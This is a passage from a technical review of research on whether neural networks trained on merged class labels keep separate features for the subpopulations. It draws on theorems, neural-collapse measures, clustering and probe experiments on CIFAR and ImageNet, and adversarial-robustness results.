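The most direct way to make the pull uneven is to label the subpopulations. Li and colleagues gave their two-layer network one output per cluster,

$$f_j(x)=\frac1h\sum_{r=1}^{h}\text{ReLU}(\langle w_{j,r},x\rangle),\qquad p_j(x)=\frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^k e^{f_i(x)}},$$

with $h$ neurons for each of the $k$ outputs, and trained it to predict the cluster. The second formula, the softmax, turns the outputs into probabilities. To get back to the original two classes, they added up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones.

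They proved that every neuron in group $j$ ends up close to a multiple of the single centre $\mu_j$. The data and the other conditions are the same as in their averaging theorem. The resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This robustness is the best possible up to a constant.

This is because the gradient from an input in cluster $j$ pulls the neurons of group $j$ towards that input with a strength proportional to $1-p_j$, and the gradient from an input in any other cluster pushes them away with a strength proportional to $p_j$. With ten clusters, all the probabilities start at about 0.1, so the neurons of group $j$ are pulled towards their own centre with strength 0.9 and pushed away from each of the others with strength 0.1. With two labels, by contrast, a positive neuron is pulled equally towards all five positive clusters.

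These neurons have no thresholds, so in the ten-cluster example a network that added their outputs would change its prediction under a perturbation of length 29.2 along the averaged direction. Once the outputs have grown large, the softmax version keeps its prediction up to a length of nearly 87.6 in that direction, because the softmax exponentiates the outputs before they are compared, so the largest dominates. It is more vulnerable to a perturbation straight towards an opposing centre, which changes its prediction at length 39.2.

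Fine labels do not force this outcome, though. Li and colleagues constructed a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly and still mixes them. For a cluster $j$ in class $s$, its single neuron computes

$$f_j(x)=\text{ReLU}\Big(\Big\langle \mu_j+\sum_{l\in J_s}\mu_l,\;x\Big\rangle\Big),$$

where $J_s$ is the set of clusters in that class. An input at $\mu_j$ gives about $2d$ at output $j$, about $d$ at the other outputs of the same class, and nothing elsewhere. The gap of $d$ is so wide that the training loss is practically zero. But each neuron still contains the whole class average, and a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ defeats the classifier. With ten clusters it takes a length of about 29, and with many clusters about twice what defeats the averaging network. The labels permit dedicated neurons, and gradient descent from small weights is what selects them.

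In the cluster model, the subpopulations of a class have nothing in common. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves results for subpopulations that share features, as poodles and wolfhounds do. Each input in its model is a set of patches. Some patches show a feature common to the whole class, about as many show a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest are noise. The features are all orthogonal and equally strong. The network applies each ReLU neuron to every patch and adds up the responses.

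At the start of training, each feature has a small group of neurons that happen to respond only to it, and these groups are about equally strong for common and subclass features. Under training on class labels, the detectors of the common feature grow about $k_y$ times as fast as those of a subclass feature, where $k_y$ is the number of subclasses. This is because the common feature appears in every input of the class, while a given subclass feature appears in only one input out of $k_y$. Once the common-feature detectors have grown enough to fit the labels, the loss is low, so the subclass detectors grow little after that. By the end, the response to a patch with the common feature is of order $\log d$, and the response to a patch with a subclass feature is at most of order $\log(d)/k_y$, which is close to zero when there are many subclasses.

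With subclass labels, both features appear equally often within each labelled group, their detectors grow at similar speeds, and the network learns both. On hard inputs, which lack the common feature and contain some distracting noise, the network trained on class labels misclassifies a substantial fraction however long it trains, while the one trained on subclass labels gets nearly all of them right.

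The neurons in this model specialise under either kind of label, but under class labels the subclass detectors stay too weak to affect the decision. The specialisation comes largely from the thresholds, which Hong and colleagues adjust by hand during training. They start out negative, so a neuron fires only if its random weights happen to line up unusually well with a patch. In the averaging proof, the thresholds start near zero, and every neuron fires for some inputs from every cluster.

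Two of the theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for merged classes. It needs the number of subclasses to grow with the dimension, and with only two subclasses the handicap would be about a factor of two. It also assumes that the subclasses share a common feature, which airplanes and dogs hardly do. Without one, the subclass detectors would compete only with one another, and since the subclasses appear equally often, the detectors should grow at the same rate. The result would be the "or" of separate detectors, but the proof does not cover this case.

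Hong and colleagues also pretrained image networks on labels of varying fineness, then fine-tuned them to sort wildlife photographs from iNaturalist 2021 into 11 broad groups. The error fell as the pretraining labels became finer, up to about a thousand classes, and then rose again. Networks pretrained on random subclass labels had the highest error, so the labels have to follow real differences between the pictures to help. These results fit the mechanism, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which features the networks learned.

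### A different target for each subpopulation

A task can also make the pull uneven without any cluster labels, by asking for a different answer in each cluster. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks to predict a number from inputs with 60 coordinates, drawn from 25 clusters. The first 25 coordinates show which cluster an input belongs to, since cluster $c$ has a mean of 1 in coordinate $c$ and 0 in the others, with little noise. The next 25 determine the answer. For an input from cluster $c$,

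$$y=g_c(x_{25+c})+\varepsilon,$$

where $g_c$ is a curve such as a sine or a cubic polynomial and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. The last ten coordinates are irrelevant. To answer correctly, a network has to work out the cluster and then read the one coordinate that matters there.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 4096 neurons, and Abedsoltan and colleagues scored each neuron in two ways. With $\mu_c$ for the mean of cluster $c$ and $v_c$ for the direction of its relevant coordinate, the specialisation score of a neuron with weights $w$ is

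$$S=\max_c \frac{\sqrt{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle^2+\langle w,v_c\rangle^2}}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 if the weights involve only the two coordinates that belong to one cluster. A neuron counts as specialised if $S$ is at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score is about firing instead of weights. For a neuron specialised to cluster $c$, with output $h(x)$, it is

$$M=\frac{\mathbb E[h(x)^2\mid c]}{\sum_{r=1}^{25}\mathbb E[h(x)^2\mid r]},$$

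the share of the neuron's squared output that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that fired equally on all clusters would score 0.04, and one that fired on a single cluster would score 1.

The experiments covered four activation functions: ReLU, GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU), and two gated ones, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through ReLU or a similar function that can switch the neuron off. The first column of the table gives the number of neurons that matter for the output, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

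| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised (share of active) | $M$ above 0.5 (share of specialised) | Both (share of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neuron reached the 0.9 threshold, so chance does not explain these shares. Specialisation also persisted when both the cluster means and the directions that determine the answer overlapped. The ReLU row has the lowest percentage, but so many ReLU neurons stay active that it still amounts to about 400 neurons that are both specialised and mostly exclusive to one cluster.

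A neuron's weights can specialise to cluster $c$ even if the neuron also fires for other clusters. The coordinate relevant to cluster $c$ varies just as much in the other 24 clusters, where it is irrelevant, so a neuron that reads it will respond to those inputs too unless its threshold or gate prevents it. Gated ReGLU neurons are the most selective, with a mean monosemanticity score of 0.95, against 0.65 for ReLU and 0.44 for GELU.

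This experiment is weak evidence about merged classes because its target depends on the cluster, so the training signal carries cluster information even without cluster labels. A network that ignored the clusters could at best predict the average of the 25 curves, which would explain only about 4% of the variation in the answers if the curves have similar spread. In the shared-label model, by contrast, a network that ignores the clusters within a class can still be almost perfectly accurate. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary network can form dedicated neurons when the task requires them, but not that it will do so when a single shared detector would be enough.

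*Revenge of Monosemanticity* cites earlier work on a closer case, in which each class consists of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin and neurons specialised to the four clusters. The two halves of a class share a label, as merged airplanes and dogs do, but their average is zero, so the network again cannot learn the class average instead of separate features.

### Starting weights and training time

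When ReLU neurons start with very small weights, those initial weights seem to have rather little effect on what each neuron learns to respond to. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on unclustered inputs to reproduce a target proportional to $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where $\theta$ is a fixed direction. Two neurons are enough, one pointing along $\theta$ and one in the opposite direction. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many other perfect solutions, in which neurons point in other directions and cancel one another's errors. Gradient descent would stay at any of these solutions if it started there.

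Neurons that start with small weights never specialise to one subpopulation. Tsikouras and colleagues proved that every neuron turns towards the target direction $\theta$ or its opposite, depending only on the sign of its output weight. Averaged over the inputs, the target's pull on a neuron does not depend on the neuron's current direction, so nothing favours its starting direction. The starting weights do determine how much of the output each neuron carries, and those shares then stay nearly constant. The inputs have no subpopulations, so the result is only indirect evidence, but the same pull makes neurons learn averages across subpopulations.

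Yang and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for clusters. Their theorem concerns four clusters with orthogonal centres of length $\tau$, two labelled $+1$ and two labelled $-1$, and a hidden layer with the activation function

$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac13z^3\ \text{ for } |z|\le1,\qquad \sigma(z)=z\mp\tfrac23\ \text{ beyond } \pm1.$$

After a certain number of training steps, any two inputs $x_1,x_2$ from one cluster and any input $x_3$ from the other cluster with the same label satisfy

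$$\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\ll\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_3)\rVert,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of hidden-layer outputs. The two clusters share a label and the representation still keeps them apart.

To see how, follow the number $\zeta=\langle w,\mu\rangle$, a neuron's response to the centre of one positive cluster before the activation. While the weights are small, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes it by roughly

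$$\zeta\;\leftarrow\;\zeta+\frac{\eta\tau^2}{8}\,\zeta^2.$$

The slope of $z^3/3$ is $z^2$, so a response that starts at 0.02 grows four times as fast as one that starts at 0.01. A response that starts negative shrinks towards zero. The same mechanism operates in a pReLU neuron with $p=3$, where the growth rate depends on how strongly the neuron already responds, so random differences at the start persist or widen. About a quarter of the neurons start out positive for one cluster of the class and negative for the other, and the proof relies on these neurons to tell the two clusters apart.

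The theorem shows only that a short stretch of training does not destroy a separation that exists before the first step. Its conditions make the centres longer than the noise, and the proof begins by showing that a random neuron's response to a centre is larger than its response to the noise in every input of that cluster. A random hidden layer therefore already separates the two clusters. Training then stops early, while every neuron is still in the cubic part of the activation. In a layer of 20 neurons, a neuron with a typical starting response grows by only about 30%.

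The theorem also involves sizes far from those used in practice. With its example values, one of the proof's conditions holds only when the input has more than $10^{90}$ dimensions. However, in simulations with eight clusters in 512 dimensions, Yang and colleagues found that the hidden layer kept sufficiently dissimilar clusters apart.

| | Averaging theorem (Li and colleagues) | Separation theorem (Yang and colleagues) |
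|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | Cubic near zero |
| Centre compared with noise | Equal length | Centre longer |
| Loss | Logistic, so well-fitted examples count less | Unhinged, so all examples always count equally |
| Starting weights | So small that the first step swamps them | Large enough to shape each neuron throughout |
| Length of training | Long | Ends while the weights are still small |
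| What the theorem compares | Each neuron's weights with the class average | Distances between representations |

The two theorems cannot formally contradict each other, because their assumptions never hold together. Almost every difference between those assumptions favours the result that each paper proves. For instance, the averaging theorem uses the logistic loss, which keeps the clusters of a class in balance, while the separation theorem uses the unhinged loss, $-y f(x)/2$, which does not. The unhinged loss approximates the logistic loss only while the scores are small, so the separation theorem applies to the early phase of training and the averaging theorem to the later phase.

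The theorems also concern different senses of "separate". The averaging theorem rules out dedicated neurons, while Yang and colleagues prove only that the clusters are separable. A network can have separable clusters without dedicated neurons, because a difference between two clusters can be small compared with a neuron's output but large compared with the scatter within each cluster. If an averaging neuron for five positive clusters in 3072 dimensions has its weights scaled so that it responds to each centre with 1, the noise moves its output by only about 0.04 from one input to the next. If its responses to two of the clusters differed by 0.1, a threshold on this one neuron would sort about 89% of their inputs correctly, although the neuron would still match the class average to within 10%.

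## Experiments that merge known classes under one label

The proofs assume that the inputs come in clusters, but a deep network trained on photographs has to form any clusters itself. To test whether it does, experimenters take a dataset with known classes, give two or more of the classes the same label, and train a network on only the merged labels. They then look for the original classes in the network's representations and score what they find against the original labels.

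A linear probe, trained on the representations with the original labels, tests whether a weighted sum of neurons can separate the classes. A clustering algorithm groups the representations by distance without using those labels, and the experimenter then compares the groups with the classes. A probe can separate classes that clustering does not. For example, if the representations vary more with pose than with breed, a clustering algorithm will probably group pictures of poodles and wolfhounds by pose, while a probe trained on breed labels can still separate the breeds.

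### Why there might be nothing to find

In neural collapse, long training shrinks the last-layer representations of each class towards a single point. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as an encoder that maps each class to essentially one code word. If airplanes and dogs share a label and all get the same code word, no probe or clustering algorithm can separate them, so neural collapse is a reason to expect both tests to fail.

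The usual measure of the shrinking, called variability collapse or NC1, is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac1C\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the representations around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger stands for an inverse taken only in the directions where the class means differ, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the matrix. Roughly, NC1 is the scatter inside the classes divided by the spread between them, and under neural collapse it goes to zero.

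Most proofs of neural collapse treat each picture's representation as a free variable that training can place anywhere. The loss then depends only on the labels, so the collapsed arrangement is the best one whatever the pictures contain. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, put the inputs back in. They proved that in a two-layer network each class collapses to one direction, not one point. In the limit, up to the overall scale of the weights, an input $x$ of class $k$ has the representation

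$$\langle s_k u_k,\,x\rangle\;\bar\phi_k,$$

where $\bar\phi_k$ is a fixed pattern of neuron outputs for the class, $u_k$ is a fixed direction in the input and $s_k$ is a constant. Two inputs of the same class can therefore differ only in how strongly they produce the pattern. But the theorem requires any two inputs with the same label to be positively correlated. Clusters with orthogonal centres under one label fail that condition, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens to airplanes merged with dogs.

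A tiny NC1 doesn't rule out recovering the subpopulations either. Suppose two merged classes have means at 0 and 1 along one direction. Inside each class, the two subpopulations lie 0.01 to either side of the class mean, and the pictures in each subpopulation scatter by about 0.001. Then $\Sigma_W$ is about 0.0001, $\Sigma_B$ is 0.25 and NC1 is about 0.0002, which looks like complete collapse. But the gap between the subpopulations is twenty times the scatter, so a threshold separates them perfectly. Shrinking all within-class distances tenfold would divide NC1 by a hundred and leave the subpopulations just as easy to separate.

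Collapse is also often far from complete. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of within-class to between-class variation measured in 2020 was about $10^{-4}$ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Ten clusters, then five

Yang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on their five merged pairs from CIFAR-10 and first checked that neural collapse had occurred for the five labels, which it had. They then measured the average squared distance between the representations of every two original classes,

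$$D_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{a\in i,\;b\in j}\,\lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert^2,$$

where $h(a)$ is the last-layer representation of picture $a$, and the average runs over all pairs of a picture $a$ from class $i$ and a picture $b$ from class $j$. If only the labels mattered, the distance between airplanes and dogs would be as small as the distance between one airplane and another. If only the pictures mattered, it would be as large as the distance between airplanes and ships.

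The result was in between, and it changed during training. Distances within each original class shrank first, so the representations initially formed ten clusters. After the training error reached zero, distances within each merged pair shrank too, and the ten clusters drew together into five. But even at the end, airplanes were closer to other airplanes than to dogs. Plots of each merged class showed two well-separated groups that matched the original classes, and these remained after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The long run is useful because the paper's theorem on separable clusters covers only an early stretch of training.

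They also tried the opposite, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The representations again moved toward ten clusters first, despite the twenty labels, and traces of that grouping remained at the end of training.

To measure how much of the original labelling was left, Yang and colleagues used clustering and a probe together:

1. They reduced the training representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours near each other.
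2. Within each merged class, they ran k-means, which divides points among a chosen number of centres, and asked for two clusters.
3. They treated the ten resulting clusters as labels and trained a linear classifier to predict them from the original, unreduced representations.
4. They scored this classifier on the CIFAR-10 test set with its ten true labels, using whichever matching of clusters to classes gave the highest accuracy.

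The accuracy was above 93%, about the same as the network reaches when it trains on all ten labels and as a probe reaches with the true labels. The t-SNE plots are weaker evidence because t-SNE exaggerates small gaps. The linear classifier works on the representations themselves and on new pictures, which shows that the separation is real and linear.

The procedure benefits from the prior information that each merged class contains exactly two original classes, and from using the true labels in the final matching. Splitting each merged class in half arbitrarily would already score about 50%, since the merged label narrows every picture down to two options. The 93% should be compared with that baseline rather than with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

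Pairing the classes by index number makes the task easier still. Cats are paired with ships and dogs with airplanes, so the merged labels already train the network to tell cats from dogs. They also train it to tell automobiles from trucks and deer from horses. The distinctions the labels omit are mostly between an animal and a vehicle, which is about the easiest distinction in CIFAR-10. The only pair without a vehicle is bird and horse.

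This pairing may also push the network towards separate features. The network has to distinguish dogs from cats, and airplanes from ships and birds, so a feature that detects muzzles helps only with the dogs. This pressure is absent from the cluster model behind the averaging theorem, where every cluster is equally different from every other.

### Related and unrelated subpopulations

If that is right, recovery should get harder when the classes under one label resemble each other. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially sorted into 20 groups of five, such as aquatic mammals. A ResNet-18 trained to predict the 20 groups separated only some of the classes inside them. Among the vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped with each other but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs mixed with lobsters but not with the other invertebrates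 in their group. When Yang and colleagues instead sorted the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the classes inside each group separated much better.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, made the same comparison on larger photographs. They used BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes together only if they share some visual features. Their main dataset has 13 groups, including birds, furniture and garments, with four ImageNet classes in each. They trained networks on the 13 group labels, then clustered the representations of held-out pictures within each group at many layers. The number of clusters was the number of original classes multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10, which allows for structure finer than the ImageNet classes.

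They scored the clusters in two ways. Purity is the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Adjusted mutual information measures how well a picture's cluster predicts its class, corrected so that random clusters score about 0 and perfect ones score 1. With the natural groups, both scores were low. In a preliminary test on the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an older image network, purity was about 0.37 on each of three BREEDS datasets, compared with a minimum possible purity of 0.25 for four classes in a group.

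Nguyen and Kornblith then assigned the ImageNet classes to the 13 groups at random. The adjusted mutual information rose at every depth in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the largest increase near the end of the network. They suggest that a network can predict a group either from features that all its classes share or from different features for each class, depending on the data. When the classes in a group look very different, learning separate features for each may be the simplest strategy.

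The shuffled half of the result supports this better than the natural half. Low clustering scores mean that the differences between classes are not among the largest differences in the representation. The network may still have breed-specific features that vary less than its features for pose or background, and a probe could find them. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained probes, and probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores went up and down between neighbouring layers.

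Other experiments on natural groups agree that training on coarse labels preserves less of the distinction between finer classes when those classes are alike. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, varied the number and fineness of the training classes to see how much the learned features depended on them. According to Touvron (2021), in *Grafit*, they grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127 and tested whether features from the coarse task could separate finer labels that the network had never seen. They concluded that, in general, most such changes to the training data matter less than people had thought.

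With very few groups, though, training on the coarse labels alone discarded much of what the pictures contained in one experiment. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) trained on only 11 coarse ImageNet labels, and the resulting features were worse at matching pictures of the same fine class than features from a method that used no labels. The labels still carried useful information, since adding them to the label-free method raised the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour had the right fine class from 42.8% to 51.4%.

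Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, ran the reverse experiment, training on all 1,000 ImageNet labels and tracking how quickly the network learned broader categories (hypernyms). They sorted the classes into artifacts, animals and everything else, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell in the right group. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups after 6 epochs, compared with 64 epochs for three random groups of the same sizes.

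Yang and colleagues saw the finer grouping appear before the coarser one, which seems to contradict this result, but their coarse class "airplane or dog" is united only by its label, whereas animals share visual features. In both experiments, the network first formed the groups that share visual features and only later the ones that depended on the labels. When a class is a natural group, the early stage already achieves most of what the task requires. Once a network can recognise birds, it gains little from separating the species if the only label is "bird". Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' proof, the detectors of a common feature grow first, which leaves the subclass detectors weak.

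Late training also had similar effects in the two experiments. Malashin and colleagues measured how well distances between classes in the network's features matched distances in WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings. The correlation peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. The network gradually lost information about which classes are related, which the fine labels don't contain. Similarly, in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the two classes in each merged pair drew together once the training error was zero.

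Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how much information of this kind disappears when the training pictures all come from one narrow source, such as satellite images or microscope slides. They trained ResNet-50s on eight such datasets and computed the effective rank of the representations, roughly the number of directions over which their variation spreads. On six datasets it was close to the number of classes, between 0.86 and 1.15 directions per class, although 2048 dimensions were available. The exceptions were photographs of rocks, with about 62 directions per class, and of waste, with about 13. Pictures within a class vary a great deal in those two datasets, and that variation survived training.

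This fits the pattern, although the test didn't use merged labels. A class that combines airplanes and dogs is about as varied as a class can be, and so is a shuffled BREEDS group. The results on the low-rank datasets also don't prove that the missing information is gone. The theory in the 2026 paper explains why distance-based methods fail on such representations, but it doesn't rule out that another method could recover the information from the small variation that remains, as a linear classifier did on CIFAR-10.

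### Differences between networks, layers and runs

Recovery depends on the network as well as on the data. Yang and colleagues got the same result with DenseNet-121, another modern image network, but not with VGG. In VGG, even early in training, features from the two classes in each merged pair were as close to each other as features from the same class. They had no explanation for this difference. They also found that some learning rates and penalties on large weights gave clearer subclusters than others.

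In Nguyen and Kornblith's ResNet-50, the clustering scores rose through the network and peaked at the end. In their VGG-16, the scores peaked at the first of the three final layers and then fell. Yang and colleagues looked only at the last layer before the output, so their VGG may have separated the pairs in an earlier layer. However, VGG's layout for small pictures can differ, and nobody seems to have checked this explanation. Nguyen and Kornblith also found that adding normalisation layers (which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard range) moved the peak to an earlier layer without making it higher.

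The loss function matters mostly at the end of the network. When Nguyen and Kornblith replaced the usual loss with squared error, the scores changed little in most layers but dropped in the last few. Earlier work had found that squared error pulls the classes further apart than the usual loss does. The drop therefore looks like a stronger version of collapse, confined to the layers nearest the output.

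They also found that Vision Transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, separated the subclasses less well than ResNets did. They call the two types similarly accurate, but on these datasets they weren't:

| Accuracy on the 13 group labels | Natural groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 81.3% | 72.6% |

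Vision Transformers generally need more training images than ResNets, and this dataset has fewer than 70,000. Their lower clustering scores may therefore reflect poorer training more than the architecture. Accuracy can't fully explain the scores in the table, though, because the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 formed better clusters on the shuffled groups, where every network was less accurate.

Differences between training runs make it harder to infer a network's features from its clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network three times from different random starting weights. At every layer, the three runs had nearly identical scores for how well their clusters recovered the original classes. But the runs grouped different pictures together, and at most layers their clusters had low agreement on the adjusted Rand index (0 for unrelated groupings, 1 for identical ones).

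The last few layers of the networks trained on shuffled groups were an exception. In those layers, the runs agreed with one another and matched the original classes best. So for unrelated subpopulations, the grouping comes from the data and should appear in any run, while for natural groups, much of what a clustering algorithm finds is specific to one network.

### Whether the decision uses the subpopulations

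All these tests examine a representation after training, so they show that the subpopulations are separable, but not that any feature is dedicated to one of them or that the label depends on that feature. Two earlier experiments come closer to testing those two claims.

*Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) merged CIFAR-10 into two labels of five classes each, the same split that Li and colleagues later used. It gave a 20-layer ResNet ten outputs, five for each label, so that each original class could have its own output. The predicted probability of a label was the sum over its five outputs, and the loss depended only on that sum. If the network assigned one output to birds and another to cats, it would be representing their shared label as "bird or cat", with a separate feature for each.

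The loss gives some encouragement to do so. For a training picture with label $j$, gradient descent pushes up output $k$ of that label with a strength of

$$\frac{P_{jk}}{\sum_l P_{jl}}\Big(1-\sum_l P_{jl}\Big),$$

where $P_{jk}$ is the probability that the network gives to that output. The output that already responds most to a picture gets the strongest push, as in the pReLU networks whose neurons specialised. But a single output can also win for every picture in its class, and then the other four never learn anything.

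Müller and colleagues matched the ten outputs to the ten classes in the most favourable way and got 39.3% accuracy. Guessing at random among the five classes under the correct label would give 20%. The network's predictions were spread about as widely as an even split over 3.7 of the ten outputs. Adding a second loss that penalised the network for giving similar outputs to different pictures raised accuracy to 64.6% and the spread to the equivalent of about nine outputs. Most of the remaining errors were among cats, birds and deer, which look alike at this size and share a label, unlike in the pairs used by Yang and colleagues. Accuracy on the two labels was 94.2% both with and without the second loss, so dividing up the classes did not affect performance on the task.

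Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested whether subpopulations within a class affect the classifier's decisions. They labelled CIFAR-10 pictures as animals or objects, then mislabelled 30% of the cats as objects. They trained a wide ResNet until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. No label identified the cats as cats. On new pictures, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and was largely right about the other animals. If it had treated all animals alike, it would have misclassified about 5% of each of the six kinds.

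So the network's decision depended on whether an animal was a cat, although "cat" was not a label. Nakkiran and Bansal turned this into a general conjecture. Let $L$ be any way of sorting inputs into groups that the same kind of network could learn if it had the group labels. Then a network $f$ that fits its training labels $y$ perfectly should satisfy

$$(L(x),\,f(x))\;\approx\;(L(x),\,y)$$

on new inputs, meaning that within each group, its predictions occur in about the same proportions as the training labels. The exceptions fit the conjecture. A plain fully connected network didn't confine the errors to cats, but it can't tell cats from dogs well even with full labels. Stopping the ResNet early also removed the effect, because it had not yet fitted the wrong labels.

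This is the best evidence from merged labels that a subpopulation can affect the decision, but the wrong labels are part of the reason. Only cats were mislabelled, so the training signal indirectly singled them out. If the labels were clean, nothing in them would lead the network to treat cats differently from dogs. The result also doesn't require a cat neuron. Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training input and has no neurons. A network that places cats near other cats could produce the 30% in a similar way.

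Removing features from a network trained on clean merged labels could settle whether it relies on separate features for the merged classes, but the experiment would have to remove the right features. In the toy either-or network, an airplane gives $(1, 0)$, a dog gives $(0, 1)$ and the class score is $n_1+n_2$. A probe that separates the two would use the direction $n_1-n_2$. Amnesic probing deletes that direction and moves both pictures to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Each still scores 1, so the test would suggest that the network doesn't use the difference, although its score depends entirely on two dedicated neurons. Setting the dog neuron to zero would reveal this dependence, because the dog's score would fall to 0.

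## Experiments on robustness and separate features

An adversarial attack is also an intervention, but it changes the picture instead of the network. Changed pictures were enough to distinguish the toy mixed network from the either-or network. If robustness and separate features always occurred together, a researcher could infer a classifier's features from the attacks it withstands, without first finding the right direction to delete. That inference requires evidence that robust classifiers have separate features, and far fewer experiments test this than test whether separate features make a classifier robust.

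### Finer labels and robust accuracy

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in the plane where each subpopulation is a small disc of points. The discs centred at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on have one label, and those centred at (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on have the other. A straight line between the two diagonal rows classifies every point correctly, but it passes about 0.35 from the centres. A staircase that bends around each disc stays 0.5 away from them, which is the largest distance possible because the nearest centres with opposite labels are 1 apart.

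Sanyal and colleagues used three methods to train a deep network on two-class data made up of discs: ordinary training on the two class labels, training on a separate label for each disc (merging the predictions into two classes afterwards), and adversarial training on the two class labels. Judging from plots of the decision regions, they found that adversarial training gave the most complex boundary and the widest margins, followed by training on separate labels and then ordinary training.

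They also ran a test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 fine labels and added up its class scores within each group, and they trained another on the 20 group labels. When they attacked both, the network trained on the fine labels made fewer errors in predicting the group at every perturbation size.

Li and colleagues made the same comparison with two labels. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on MNIST, labelled as even or odd digits, and on CIFAR-10, split into its first five and last five classes. Other ResNet-18s learned all ten labels. To get a two-way answer from a ten-label network, they added up the scores of the five classes in one group and subtracted the scores of the other five. They attacked all the networks with perturbations of growing size. On both datasets the ten-label networks kept higher accuracy as the perturbations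 grew, whether the attacker was limited in the total length of the change or in the change to any one pixel. Both papers plot these results as curves, so the ranking of the networks is easier to read than the size of the gaps.

In their theorem on finer labels, Li and colleagues add up probabilities, and the softmax accounts for much of the robustness along the averaged direction. In the experiments they added up raw scores instead, so the ten-label networks were more robust without help from the softmax, which makes the result a little more impressive.

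The curves don't establish that separate features cause the improved robustness. Li and colleagues measured how well neurons match single classes in networks with a frozen feature extractor, not in the networks tested for robustness. Finer labels also carry more information about each picture, so a network that has to tell deer from horses may learn more about shape in general. That could make it harder to fool even if none of its neurons responds to deer alone. A control with random fine labels, like the one Hong and colleagues used in their accuracy experiments, would help distinguish these explanations.

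Averaging also can't be the whole cause of fragility. In the cluster model with ten clusters, it makes a network only about 2.2 times as fragile as the best classifier. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives a much larger possible gap, in which networks are only $1/\sqrt d$ as robust as an optimal classifier for inputs of dimension $d$, a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels, with no classes merged, are also easy to attack.

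### Adversarial training on merged clusters

Li and colleagues tested directly whether training for robustness separates the features. They took the synthetic data from their averaging experiments (ten clusters, five per class, in 3072 dimensions) and trained a two-layer network adversarially on the two class labels. The network had 50 neurons on each side instead of five, because adversarial training needs a wider network to work well. They tried perturbations of length 20 and 40, and 40 gave the more robust network. That is slightly more than 39.2, half the distance between opposing cluster centres, so no classifier could withstand every perturbation of that length.

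Comparing the weights with the cluster centres showed that the network had moved towards one cluster per neuron, though less clearly than a network trained on the ten cluster labels. It was far more robust than the network trained normally on two labels and slightly less robust than the one trained on ten.

The partial result may understate the separation. Each side has 50 neurons but only five columns in the comparison, so each column represents several neurons. The CLIP experiment has the same ambiguity, but here it would hide specialisation in a network that seems to have some.

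In this data set, though, adversarial training had little choice. Suppose a classifier decides by a single weighted sum with weights $w$, and every centre $\mu_j$ lies at least a distance $r$ from its boundary. The $k$ centres are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$, so

$$k\,r^2\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\langle w,\mu_j\rangle^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\;\le\;d,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r\le\sqrt{d/k}.$$

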